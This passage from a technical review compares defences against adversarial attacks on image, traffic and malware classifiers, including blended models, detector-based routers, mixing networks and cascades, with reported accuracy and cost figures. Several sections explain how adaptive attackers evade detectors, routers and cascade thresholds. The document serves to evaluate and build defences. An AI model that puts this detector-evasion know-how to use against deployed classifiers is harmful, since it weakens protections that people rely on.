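The certificate doesn't depend on the standard model, so the builder can use the most accurate one available. Bai and colleagues used one with 98.50% clean accuracy in their CIFAR-10 tests. They compared a smoothed model with a blend that had the same clean accuracy but used more noise in its robust half. With the certificate above, the blend certified more images at large radii and fewer at small ones. When smoothed models are right under large attacks, their confidence tends to be low, which makes them less suitable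 for blending than other certified models. But blending adds very little computation to a smoothed model, since smoothing already needs thousands of passes through a network for each input and the blend adds one.

### How MixedNUTS increases the difference in confidence

Many of the robust model's mistakes on clean inputs still have margins too large for the standard model to correct at a safe value of α. In *MixedNUTS*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) address this by changing the models' confidence before blending their outputs, without retraining either model. They try to leave both models' answers unchanged.

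The blend uses only the standard model's chosen class and gives it probability 1. This removes the difference between the standard model's confidence under attack and its slightly lower confidence on clean images. When the two models disagree, the blend picks the standard model's class if the robust model gives its own class a probability less than (1 − α)/α higher than the probability it gives the standard model's class. Otherwise, the blend picks the robust model's class.

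For the robust model, they transform the raw scores z before converting them into probabilities:

$$z'=s\cdot\operatorname{sgn}(u)\,|u|^{p},\qquad u=\mathrm{GELU}\big(\mathrm{LN}(z)+c\big)$$

LN rescales the scores so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. Adding the negative constant c then lowers them all. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves negative ones close to zero. Raising the result to the power p widens the gap between large and small scores, and s sets the overall scale. The transformation has only three parameters, s, p and c.

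The fitted values for CIFAR-100 were s = 0.612, p = 3.57 and c = −2.14, with α at 0.986. The blend therefore outputs the standard model's choice only if the robust model's lead over it is below about 0.014. If the robust model's best class scores 6 standard deviations above the average and its second scores 2.5, the best class has a probability of almost 1 after the transformation, so the standard model can't change the answer. If the two best classes score 3.0 and 2.8, with the others far behind, the lead is only about 0.001. The blend then outputs the standard model's choice, whether that is the second class or any of the others.

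The program that finds the parameters needs the robust model's scores for clean images it gets wrong and for attacked images it still gets right. A version of AutoAttack supplies the second set by looking for the change that reduces the margin most. For each of 512 combinations of s, p and c, the program sets α so that a chosen share of the correct answers under attack (98.5% for the two CIFAR datasets and 99% for ImageNet) keep the required margin. It then picks the combination that leaves the fewest clean mistakes above that margin.

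The search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop. Attacking 1,000 images took about an hour for CIFAR-100 and nearly three hours for ImageNet on one graphics card, but the builder can save the results. An operator can change the balance later by choosing a different share and repeating the search. Adjusting α alone is riskier here than in a plain blend, because lowering it from 0.999 to 0.99 makes the required margin ten times as large.

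The method makes two main assumptions. The first is that the standard model is right on every clean image that the robust model gets right. Exceptions make the fitted parameters slightly worse than optimal but don't weaken the protection. The second is that the transformation never changes the robust model's chosen class. This was nearly true in the tests, where the robust model's clean accuracy fell from 93.27% to 93.25% on CIFAR-10 and didn't change on the other two datasets.

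As a shortcut, the search attacks the robust model before its final transformation. This gave an estimate that 50% of the robust model's mistakes on clean CIFAR-100 images would stay above the required margin, but the figure was 67% when the attacks targeted the transformed model. The estimate is too rough to replace a full test of the finished blend.

### MixedNUTS results and when to use it

The table compares each blend with its two component models. Each pair of figures shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack, which Bai and colleagues adapted to the blend. The last column applies the exchange rate k to these figures.

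| Dataset | Standard model | MixedNUTS | Robust model | Values of k for which the blend is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% / 0% | 95.19% / 69.71% | 93.27% / 71.07% | 0.05 to 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% / 0% | 83.08% / 41.80% | 75.22% / 42.67% | 0.20 to 9.0 |
| ImageNet | 86.18% / 0% | 81.48% / 58.50% | 78.92% / 59.56% | 0.08 to 2.4 |

On CIFAR-100, the blend's clean accuracy is 7.86 points higher than the robust model's, and its robust accuracy is 0.87 points lower. The robust model alone is better only if k, the weight on robust accuracy relative to clean accuracy, is above about 9. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, k exceeds 9 only when attacks make up more than about 90% of inputs. If an attacked error is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the blend is better than either model alone when attacks make up between about 0.2% and 8% of inputs.

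The gain is largest on CIFAR-100 because the robust model has the most clean accuracy to recover there. The case for blending is weaker on CIFAR-10, and has weakened further since the tests. The blend's clean accuracy is 1.51 points higher than the current RobustBench leader's, but its robust accuracy is 4.00 points lower, so the blend is better only if k is below about 0.38. A builder could use the newer model in a blend, but would have to measure its margins first.

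The transformation accounts for much of the benefit. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, a blend without it had 77.6% clean and 39.9% robust accuracy, while MixedNUTS had 82.8% and 41.6%. Bai and colleagues also blended TRADES models on CIFAR-10, and found that MixedNUTS offered a better range of trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy than either the plain blend or TRADES.

Some of this advantage might come from running two networks. To check, they trained a larger TRADES model that matched the blend in size and compute, and it did no better than the original. This is only modest evidence against that explanation, because they think the training settings probably didn't suit the larger network. With suitable settings, larger robust models often improve, as Wang and colleagues found with plain adversarial training.

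The robust accuracy figures seem fairly reliable. A standard model that reports only its chosen class gives an attacker no usable gradient, which can hide weaknesses, so Bai and colleagues attacked the blend through a smooth substitute that mostly bypasses the transformation. With the transformation fully in place, measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 42.97% instead of 41.80%. Square, the part of AutoAttack that doesn't use gradients, also found 12 images that the other attacks had missed, compared with none when the attacks used the substitute.

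### Blending two mixtures of experts

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, apply the same formula to mixture-of-experts models, which contain several "expert" networks and a small router that decides which of them process an input. Their main version has four experts and uses one at a time. They train one such model for clean accuracy and another for robustness, then average the two models' outputs.

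The two models can also be trained together, with the aim of increasing the robust model's margin. Each training step first updates the robust model on attacked images, then updates both models to make the blend more accurate on clean images. At α = 0.7, the average margin rose for all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with increases ranging from 1.25% for ships to 14.42% for dogs.

| CIFAR-10 blend, α = 0.7 | Clean accuracy | PGD on the whole blend | AutoAttack on the whole blend | AutoAttack aimed at the standard half |
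|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately | 89.81% | 67.81% | 33.64% | 14.34% |
| Trained together | 92.29% | 74.62% | 54.55% | 45.55% |

Joint training clearly helps, but the PGD figures greatly overstate robustness. The separately trained blend seems to keep two-thirds of its answers under PGD but keeps only a third under AutoAttack. An attack aimed at its standard half lowers its accuracy to 14.34%. Since an attacker can choose the most damaging method, the lowest figure in each row is the best available upper limit on robust accuracy.

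Signs of this problem appeared before any blending. The standard mixture of experts kept 52.54% accuracy under PGD, although standard models normally score close to zero. When Zhang and colleagues aimed PGD at the experts alone, accuracy fell to 3.11%. A router that picks a single expert can block the gradients that an attack on the whole model needs. *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang et al., 2026) later found that attacking the components of video models jointly exposed further weaknesses, so even the lowest figures in the table may be too high.

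When the two models were trained separately and the attack targeted the standard model, raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 barely improved PGD accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the robust model's lack of confidence. Joint training reduces the problem but makes blending much less convenient, because the builder has to train two models again and can't replace one later without checking whether the other still suits it.

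On TinyImageNet, with a much smaller attack radius of 2/255, joint training raised clean accuracy from 80.74% to 84.91%, but accuracy under AutoAttack aimed at the standard half rose only from 26.88% to 28.82%. These results are too weak to justify choosing a blended mixture of experts over MixedNUTS for a system that may face capable attackers.

### Running costs and dependence on confidence

A blend runs both models on every input, even though most inputs in most applications are ordinary. The extra computation depends on the models' relative sizes. MixedNUTS needed about 25% more computation than its robust model alone on CIFAR-10, 39% more on CIFAR-100 and 101% more on ImageNet, where the two models were almost the same size. If the two models run at the same time on separate hardware, the delay is roughly that of the slower model. Both models also have to fit in memory, which may rule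 out a blend on a small device.

MixedNUTS uses only the standard model's predicted class, so the builder can switch to a more accurate standard model without refitting the parameters. The replacement can even be an outside service that doesn't return probabilities.

Replacing or adjusting the robust model takes more care. Developers often rescale a model's raw scores so that its confidence matches how often it is right. This doesn't change the model's own answers, but it can change the blend's. A two-class model with scores of 4 and 0 has a margin of 0.96. Halving the scores reduces the margin to 0.76, below the 0.82 that a plain blend needs at α = 0.55. After any such change, the builder should therefore choose α again and repeat the attacks.

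Bai and colleagues found the useful pattern of confidence in a varied group of robust models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but all three are image benchmarks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a weighted average of two safety classifiers for a language model resisted attacks better than either alone, although it averages raw scores and doesn't pair a standard model with a robust one. Anyone who wants to blend models for malware, sound or text can check the main condition with little work before building anything, by comparing the robust model's margins on attacked inputs it gets right with its margins on clean inputs it gets wrong. If the two sets of margins overlap heavily, no value of α will correct many clean mistakes without also losing many correct answers under attack.

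## Routing suspected attacks to the robust model

A blend with a fixed weight gives the robust model the same influence on every input, although most inputs are usually harmless. A router can instead choose a model for each input. In the simplest design, a detector scores how likely an input is to be an attack. Inputs that score above a threshold go to the robust model, and the rest go to the standard model. Only one model has to process each input, so a router with a small detector can also use less compute than a blend. But the whole system now depends on the detector, and attackers can try to fool it too.

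### How the detector determines both accuracies

A detector has two rates that matter here. The detection rate, D, is the share of attacked inputs that it flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags. If A is clean accuracy and R is robust accuracy, the router's accuracies are

$$A_{\text{router}}=(1-F)\,A_{\text{standard}}+F\,A_{\text{robust}}$$

$$R_{\text{router}}=(1-D)\,R_{\text{standard}}+D\,R_{\text{robust}}$$

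In the ResNet-18 pair from the earlier calculations, the standard model has 95.28% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the robust model has 83.53% and 40.75%. Suppose a detector sends 90% of attacks and 5% of ordinary inputs to the robust model. Clean accuracy is then 0.95 × 95.28% + 0.05 × 83.53%, or about 94.7%, which is only 0.6 points below the standard model's. Accuracy under attack is 0.9 × 40.75%, or about 36.7%.

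Suppose attackers find out how the detector works and reduce its detection rate to 20%. Accuracy under attack falls to about 8%, but clean accuracy stays at 94.7%, so an operator who monitors only clean accuracy won't notice the drop. Against such attackers, D should be the share of inputs for which they can't find any permitted change that both escapes the detector and fools the standard model.

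Whether a router is worth having depends on the exchange rate k. With this pair, the robust model alone is better than the standard one when k is above 0.29. A router is better than the standard model when k is above 0.29 × F/D, and better than the robust model alone when k is below 0.29 × (1 − F)/(1 − D). With 90% detection, the router is the best of the three for any k between about 0.016 and 2.7. With 20% detection, that range shrinks to 0.07 to 0.34. If D is no higher than F, the router is not the best option at any k, because flagging inputs at random would work just as well.

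These formulas assume that flagged inputs are no harder than others. But a detector may raise most of its false alarms on blurred or unusual images, which the robust model is more likely to get wrong. The builder should therefore measure the robust model's accuracy on the images the detector flags.

### When most alarms are false

If 0.1% of a million inputs are attacks, the detector that catches 90% of attacks with a 5% false-alarm rate flags 900 of the 1,000 attacks and 49,950 of the 999,000 ordinary inputs. Under 2% of the flagged inputs are attacks. For half of them to be attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%.

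With this many false alarms, a system that rejects every flagged input would reject about 47,600 ordinary inputs that the standard model would have classified correctly. The router instead sends them to the robust model, which gets most of them right, so the false alarms add only about 5,900 mistakes. The larger the gap in clean accuracy between the two models, the more mistakes each false alarm adds on average. That gap is 11.75 points for the ResNet-18 pair but only about 5 points for the two CIFAR-10 models in MixedNUTS, so a router using those models could raise about twice as many false alarms for the same number of added mistakes.

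If all errors are equally harmful, the router still isn't worth having at this attack share, because it prevents only 367 errors on attacked inputs. The table shows the results if an error on an attacked input does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one.

| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Harm per million inputs, in ordinary mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model alone | 95.28% | 0% | 147,000 |
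| Robust model alone | 83.53% | 40.75% | 224,000 |
| Router, 90% detection | 94.69% | 36.68% | 116,000 |
| Router, 20% detection | 94.69% | 8.15% | 145,000 |

With 90% detection, the router does about a fifth less harm than the standard model. With 20% detection, it is barely worth building.

The number of alarms is also a poor guide to the number of attacks. If attacks doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% of inputs, the number of alarms would rise by less than 2%. To estimate the share of inputs that are attacks, an operator has to investigate a sample of the flagged inputs.

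### How attackers evade detectors

Researchers turned to detection because they had struggled to build models that classify attacked images correctly, and recognising an attack seemed easier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers against three types of attacker. The first did not know there was a detector, the second knew everything about it, and the third knew how it worked but had to train a copy to practise on.

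Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against attackers who did not know about them. Attackers could evade each of the ten by targeting it specifically. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Keeping a detector's parameters secret did not protect it, because attacks designed on a copy also worked on the original.

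One of the detectors, a classifier with an extra class for attacks, recognised 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attackers did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it directly, they succeeded every time, and the average change to the image had to be only 10% larger. On CIFAR-10, detectors of this kind had to flag 40% of ordinary images to recognise 70% of attacks, even when the attacker was unaware of them. A high detection rate against unaware attackers is therefore very weak evidence of how a router will perform once people start probing it.

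### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) that a good enough detector could be turned into a robust classifier. He defines a classifier that can reject an input instead of answering as robust on an image at radius ε if it classifies the unaltered image correctly and, for every change within that radius, either rejects the altered image or still classifies it correctly.

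Suppose we have such a system and want to classify an image that an attacker has changed by at most ε/2. We run the system on the image and accept its answer if it gives one. If it rejects the image, we search all the images within ε/2 of it for one that the system doesn't reject, and use the system's answer for that image.

The search always finds an image the system accepts, because the original image is accepted and lies within ε/2 of the attacked image. Any image it finds is also within ε/2 of the attacked image, and so within ε of the original. The system never gives a wrong answer within that distance, so its answer for the image found is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

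The resulting classifier is far too slow to use, since nobody knows an efficient way to search so many images, but it needs no more training data than the original system. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited by data, not computation, so a claim to detect attacks at 8/255 should surprise us about as much as a claim to classify them at 4/255. He argues this from experience and doesn't prove that slow computation is useless. Bartoldson and colleagues later showed that more computation during training does help, although Tramèr's construction uses its extra computation when classifying an input.

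By the same test, the example's 90% detection rate is a very optimistic assumption against attackers who know the system. The standard model gets 4.72% of clean images wrong, and the detector falsely flags 5% and misses 10% of attacks. Even if these failures never overlap, the combination is robust on about 80% of images at 8/255. If the 90% rate held against every possible attack, Tramèr's construction would give a classifier with about 80% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best comparable classifier he cites, trained without external data, had about 79%.

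Tramèr checked 14 published detectors in this way, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at an ℓ2 radius of 2.9, while the best classifier reached only 30% at half that radius. Another detector's claim covered changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit, so an attacker could replace one digit with another.

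Most of the claims were too strong because the designers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks. Some had tried adaptive attacks, but probably weak ones. Later researchers completely defeated many of the 14 detectors.

Results for detectors with certified robustness fit the theory closely, and weak attacks can't inflate certified figures. One certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy against changes of up to 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. Being able to reject inputs therefore seems to help a system withstand changes about twice as large. A router gains less from this than a system that rejects inputs, because the robust model still has to classify each flagged input correctly.

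### A detector trained against attacks on itself

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, tested their detector much more severely than most earlier designers did. They leave the original classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, the verifier, to check its answers. During training, they alter images to fool both networks at once and teach the verifier to recover the original class. The detector flags an input when the verifier gives the classifier's chosen class a probability below a threshold. They set the threshold for each class to flag about 5% of ordinary inputs.

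The table shows the share of successful attacks that the detector flagged at a false-alarm rate of 5%. All the attacks targeted the classifier and the detector together. The ℓ∞ attack started from AutoAttack's results and refined them to evade the detector.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ attack, radius 8/255 | ℓ2 attack, radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 39.0% | 2.7% |
| SVHN | 43.0% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | 46.9% | 62.0% |

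The verifier's training used only ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the detector was less likely to flag an ℓ2 attack than an ordinary image, so a router would do better to flag inputs at random. The detector did much better on STL-10, perhaps because those images are larger and an ℓ2 radius of 3.0 allows less change to each pixel.

Even the ℓ∞ results are far below the 90% in the example. A detection rate of 39% would give the ResNet-18 router an accuracy of about 16% under attack. Raising the threshold so that the detector flags only 1% of ordinary inputs would recover 0.5 points of clean accuracy, but it would reduce detection to 21.5% and accuracy under attack to about 9%. The higher threshold is better only if k is below about 0.07. This calculation is only a rough guide because it combines results from different models.

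Vashagh and Razavi-Far found that most of the improvement over simpler detectors came from training the verifier against attacks on itself. That training also made the verifier less accurate than the classifier on clean CIFAR-10 images (85.7% compared with 93.0%). The verifier has in effect become a robust model, with the usual loss of clean accuracy. We might expect this if detection and robust classification are nearly the same problem.

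### A network that sets the mixing weight

Adaptive smoothing replaces the router's choice between two models with a mixing weight, α, for each input. Bai and colleagues train a third network, called the mixing network, to choose α. They prove that an ideal choice of α would make the system right whenever either model is right, as long as no altered image could have come from two different classes. The system would then have the standard model's clean accuracy and the robust model's robust accuracy. The proof doesn't provide a way to find this ideal choice, so the mixing network has to learn an approximation.

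Some attacks are better sent to the standard model than to the robust one. An attack aimed at the robust model often has little effect on the standard model, because the two have different weaknesses. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, Bai and colleagues attacked blends with many fixed values of α. The robust model did better on the attacked images when α was at most 0.9967, and the standard model did better above that. The mixing network therefore has to detect an attack and recognise which model it targets.

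The mixing network, a modified ResNet-18, is based on an earlier detector that attackers could evade almost completely by targeting the detector and classifier together. The earlier detector used internal signals from one model, while the mixing network uses signals from two layers of each model, so it can compare how they respond to an image. Both models have to process every input, so adaptive smoothing takes more compute than a fixed blend.

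Bai and colleagues keep the standard and robust models unchanged while training the mixing network on clean and attacked images. They vary the attack radius and the number of steps so that the network doesn't learn to recognise just one attack. The attacks also try, to a varying degree, to push α down, which gives the vulnerable standard model more influence. The loss has three parts:

$$\ell=c_1\,\ell_{\text{answer}}+c_2\,\ell_{\text{choice}}+c_3\,\ell_{\text{answer}}\,\ell_{\text{choice}}$$

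ℓ_answer measures how wrong the system's final answer is, and ℓ_choice measures how far α is from favouring the model that should have had priority. The constants set their relative importance. With ℓ_answer alone, the mixing network would rarely learn when to prefer the standard model, because the robust model has partly memorised its training images. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the robust model was right on 93.01% of training images but only 45.55% of test images. But ℓ_choice alone would penalise every wrong choice equally, even on images where both models give the same answer. The product of the two adds a further penalty when both the choice and the answer are poor.

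The table shows results on CIFAR-100 for three mixing networks, each trained against a different attack. In the grey-box attack, the attacker can use the gradients of the two main models but not those of the mixing network. In the other attacks, the attacker uses all three networks, and in the last one the attacker also tries to lower α.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Grey-box PGD | White-box PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack that also lowers α |
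|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey-box PGD | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% | 23.78% |
| White-box PGD | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% | 26.17% |
| White-box AutoAttack | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% | 32.80% |

The robust model alone has 69.17% clean accuracy and 36.98% accuracy under AutoAttack. A mixing network trained on the weakest attack seems to match the robust model under that attack, but loses more than 13 points under AutoAttack. Training the network against AutoAttack recovers most of this loss but lowers clean accuracy by about three points.

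Out of 10,000 test images, the system trained against AutoAttack classifies 1,173 more clean images correctly than the robust model alone, but 404 fewer attacked images. It is therefore better than the robust model if k is below about 2.9. The same method worked less well on CIFAR-10, where it gained 6.6 points of clean accuracy over a TRADES model but lost 10.3 points under AutoAttack, so it is better there only if k is below about 0.64.

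These tests include adaptive attacks, which makes them more convincing than the claims made for most earlier detectors. Explicitly trying to lower α made almost no difference, probably because AutoAttack could already use the mixing network's gradients. However, Bai and colleagues designed the attacks on their own defence, and in the table the mixing network is weaker against attacks it hasn't trained on. An attacker with a new method might do considerably better.

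With a stronger robust model, adaptive smoothing reached 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, about ten points more clean accuracy and four points less robustness than that robust model alone. MixedNUTS, the later blend with a fixed weight, has 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy there, so adaptive smoothing is better only if k is below about 0.7. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS has almost the same clean accuracy as adaptive smoothing (95.19% vs. 95.23%) and is 1.65 points more robust, although it uses a slightly different robust model. Most builders should try MixedNUTS first because it also has no mixing network to train or for attackers to fool.

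### Keeping a guarantee with a lower limit on α

A router that sends unflagged inputs to the standard model sets α to 0 for those inputs, so there is no defence against an attack that the detector misses. The builder can prevent this by setting a minimum α above 0 that the router can't override.

The guarantee for a fixed blend then applies with α set to its lowest permitted value, because a higher α only reduces the confidence margin that the robust model needs. If α can never fall below 0.8, a margin of 0.25 is enough, even if the attacker completely controls both the router and the standard model. As with a fixed blend, this minimum has to be at least 0.5, and the margin can be proven to hold only if the robust model is certified.

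The limit makes routing less useful on ordinary inputs, because the standard model can't correct the robust model's more confident mistakes, even when the detector is certain that an image is harmless. In effect, the builder sets the minimum protection by choosing a fixed blend, and the router can only add to it. This seems a sensible design for any system whose detector hasn't withstood serious adaptive attacks.

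### Choosing among defences for intrusion detection

Some routers choose among many defended models. Chen, Gungor and colleagues (2025), in *DYNAMITE*, built one for software that classifies network traffic as normal or as one of several types of intrusion. They trained models with nine defences, including adversarial training, TRADES and methods that filter the input. They ran attacked samples through all nine and labelled each sample with the defence that worked best. They then trained a program based on decision trees to predict that label, so that in use it can choose a defence without trying all nine.

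Chen and colleagues used six attacks, training the selector at one attack strength and testing it at others. They report F1 scores, which combine missed detections and false alarms, averaged over the classes of traffic. On UNSW-NB15, a dataset of real and synthetic traffic, DYNAMITE averaged 77.5% under attack. The best single defence averaged 69.6%, and a perfect choice of defence would have averaged 79.2%. On WUSTL-IIoT, which contains traffic from industrial devices, the three figures were 66.7%, 58.5% and 75.2%. Selecting a defence took less than a millisecond per sample, compared with 22 to 24 milliseconds for trying all of them. They report no scores for unattacked traffic, so it isn't clear how much performance the system loses there.

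The successor system does have such scores. In *SAGE* (2025), Chen, Gungor and colleagues use ten defences, nine attacks and four datasets. They also reduce the work of training by labelling only the most informative samples, in one case 1% of those available.

| Dataset | SAGE, unattacked | Undefended model, unattacked | SAGE, attacked | Best single defence, attacked | Perfect choice, attacked |
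|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 94.8% | 90.7% | 85.0% | 76.2% | 93.4% |
| WUSTL-IIoT | 98.8% | 94.2% | 61.4% | 59.5% | 83.3% |
| X-IIoTID | 98.2% | 98.4% | 84.9% | 80.3% | 95.9% |
| Edge-IIoTset | 97.8% | 94.4% | 82.6% | 79.7% | 86.5% |

On unattacked traffic, SAGE scores at least as well as the undefended model on three datasets and almost as well on the fourth. Its gains under attack are modest except on UNSW-NB15. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 201% over the best single defence, comes from WUSTL-IIoT, where the average score rose by only two points. Most of that 201% comes from one attack, on which the single defence scored 2.1% and SAGE scored 40.5%, an improvement of 1,800%. The single defence did better than SAGE on five of the nine attacks.

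Neither system faced an adaptive attack on its selector. Chen and colleagues generated all the attacks in advance, so no attacker tried to make the selector choose a weak defence. SAGE's results on unfamiliar attacks also suggest that its selector is fragile. Leaving one attack out of the training data reduced the score on that attack from 36.2% to 1.0% on WUSTL-IIoT, and leaving out another reduced its score from 70.5% to 31.1% on Edge-IIoTset. The averages over all nine attacks changed little because the other attacks were still familiar, but a real attacker could choose the unfamiliar one.

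A company that already maintains several defended models could use a selector like this against known attack tools. Against attackers who study the system, the company should assume no more protection than the weakest defence the selector can choose.

### AdROD's switch for road vehicles

A vehicle's camera captures the same object many times as the vehicle approaches, which gives a detector more evidence than a single image does. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses these repeated views to protect a model that finds road signs, people and vehicles. The attacks are printed patches, such as a sticker on a stop sign, that make the model miss an object. Tramèr's proof doesn't cover such patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't behave like a distance.

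AdROD's robust component is a group of up to ten altered versions of the camera model. A small network generates them from random numbers for each new frame, so an attacker can't know exactly which versions will be running. Each version also processes an image with the pixels shuffled differently within small blocks. Wu and colleagues train the versions on ordinary images only. A patch that fools one version often fails on another, so the group can find objects that the original model misses.

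The always-on mode, AdROD-I, runs the whole group on every frame. AdROD-II normally runs only the original model and a tracker, which predicts where each object should appear next. Objects usually shrink or move out of view before they disappear. If one vanishes abruptly and is still missing after three frames, the tracker switches on the group. The altered versions then run one at a time until one finds the missing object. If they keep failing, the system issues a warning and switches the group off.

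When there is no attack, AdROD-II takes 3% longer than the undefended model and processes 68.7 frames a second on a small onboard computer. Under attack, it averages 13.9 frames a second, compared with 5.4 for AdROD-I, the always-on mode. In a test approaching a real stop sign with a printed patch, the patch hid the sign from the undefended model in 78% of frames at 12 to 8 metres and in every frame at 8 to 4 metres. Over the whole approach, the patch succeeded in 2.5% of frames against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II.

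A separate test in a third-party vehicle security challenge was less favourable. The camera had a wider view, so the sign looked smaller. Two versions of the patch succeeded in 76% and 72% of frames against the undefended model, 34% to 35% against AdROD-II, and 31% and 22% against AdROD-I.

Safety depends on whether the car stops. In simulations with a patched stop sign, neither mode missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, AdROD-II occasionally missed one, because the car had less time to track the sign and then detect that it had vanished. The misses became more frequent when the simulated computer could process only 5 to 10 frames a second, while AdROD-I still missed none.

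Wu and colleagues tested adaptive attacks only on the always-on mode. Their attacker knew the whole design except the random numbers in use. The best attack hid stop signs in 25.7% of images, compared with 19.5% for a patch designed only against the original model. Disagreement among the altered versions is the usual sign of an attack, but trying to prevent it made the patch less effective. These results are encouraging for the robust component, but they don't show how well AdROD-II's tracker would withstand an attack aimed at it.

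The tracker also can't detect that an object has disappeared unless the camera model has found that object at least once. If a patch hides a sign the whole time it is in view, AdROD-II never switches on its defence. Wu and colleagues think this is hard to achieve in practice, since patches tend to fail at some distances and angles, but they suggest running the group periodically as a precaution. These checks would use some of the computing time that the on-demand mode saves, but they would give the vehicle some protection that doesn't depend on the tracker.

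## Passing inputs from cheap models to costly ones

A cascade uses the models' own confidence to choose a model for each input, so it doesn't need the detector that a router does. A model that needs little computation processes every input first, and the system passes an input to a larger model only if the first isn't confident in its answer. This can save a lot of computation, but attackers can make the first model confidently wrong, so that the input never reaches the larger one, or lower its confidence on so many inputs that the larger one can't keep up.

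### Thresholds and the order of the models

Suppose a malware scanner's first model scores each file from 0 (harmless) to 1 (malicious), and the builder sets an accept threshold of 0.04 and a reject threshold of 0.96. The scanner accepts a file that scores 0.01, blocks one that scores 0.98 and passes one that scores 0.40 to the next stage. Scores between the two thresholds form the undecided band. A classifier with many classes usually needs only one threshold, on the confidence margin, and passes on any input whose margin is below it.

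The order of the models strongly affects robustness. If a standard model goes first, an attacker only has to make it confidently wrong, which is easy because Bai and colleagues' standard model was as confident when fooled as when it was right. A cascade that starts with such a model will be hardly more robust than the model alone, however good the second stage is.

Running the robust model first works better. The system can skip the standard model whenever the robust model's margin is above (1 − α)/α, because the standard model then can't change a blend's answer. This gives the same answers as the blend with less computation, so it keeps the blend's guarantee.

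### What each design costs to run

The average cost of a two-stage cascade is

$$C=c_1+s\,c_2$$

where c₁ is the cost of the first stage, c₂ is the cost of the second and s is the share of inputs passed on. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *GateDrain*, measured these quantities for a system that classifies CIFAR-100 images. A small model on a local device takes 1.30 milliseconds per image, and a large model on a data-centre chip takes 27.4. The small model passes on images with a margin below 0.72, about 46% of them, so the average is 1.30 + 0.46 × 27.4, or 13.9 milliseconds. The small model alone is 74.25% accurate and the large one 90.81%. The cascade reaches 89.83%, so it halves the large model's average time for a loss of one point of accuracy.

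The combined system's accuracy is harder to predict than its cost. The images the small model passes on are not a random sample, so the large model's overall accuracy doesn't show how well it will do on them. The builder has to measure the large model's accuracy on those images.

The same approach gives the compute needed for the other designs. A single model uses c, and an always-on blend uses c₁ + c₂. A router uses d + (1 − f)c₁ + f·c₂, where d is the detector's compute and f is the share of inputs it flags. The table uses Gu and colleagues' times for the two models and assumes that they take up 10 and 400 megabytes of memory. It also assumes that the detector takes 1 millisecond and 20 megabytes, and flags 5% of inputs.

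| Design | Average time | Slowest case | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 1.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 10 MB |
| Large model alone | 27.4 ms | 27.4 ms | 400 MB |
| Always-on blend, one model after the other | 28.7 ms | 28.7 ms | 410 MB |
| Detector-based router | 3.6 ms | 28.4 ms | 430 MB |
| Cascade, 46% passed on | 13.9 ms | 28.7 ms | 410 MB |

The router has the lowest average latency of the two-model designs, but only if such a small detector is good enough, which is doubtful against capable attackers. A cascade that passed on 10% of inputs would average 4.0 milliseconds. No two-model design uses less memory than the large model alone, and running the two models in turn makes the slowest case longer. If a system has a strict deadline of 28 milliseconds, the average is irrelevant, and the builder would need a single model or a blend that runs both models at once on separate hardware.

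A cascade is faster on average than its second model alone only if s is below 1 − c₁/c₂. Here that limit is about 95%, so the cascade can pass on most inputs and still be faster. If the two models are equally fast, the limit is zero, and the cascade can still be faster than a blend but never faster than one model alone.

### A malware scanner with three stages

Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built a cascade modelled on commercial antivirus products and tested it under attack. It has three stages:

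- Signatures. The scanner compares each file with 236 byte patterns from known malware and a list of 2,648 known Windows files. This takes hundredths of a second.
- Static analysis. A model based on decision trees examines the file without running it. Preparing the file for this model takes about 0.26 seconds.
- Dynamic analysis. An emulator, which imitates Windows, runs the file, and a neural network classifies its behaviour. Emulation takes about 8.1 seconds.

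In the standard version (the full pipeline), the static model can block a file but never accept one, so every apparently harmless file that isn't on the list of known files goes through emulation. The other versions also accept a file early if its static score is at or below a threshold δ, and block it if the score is at or above 1 − δ.

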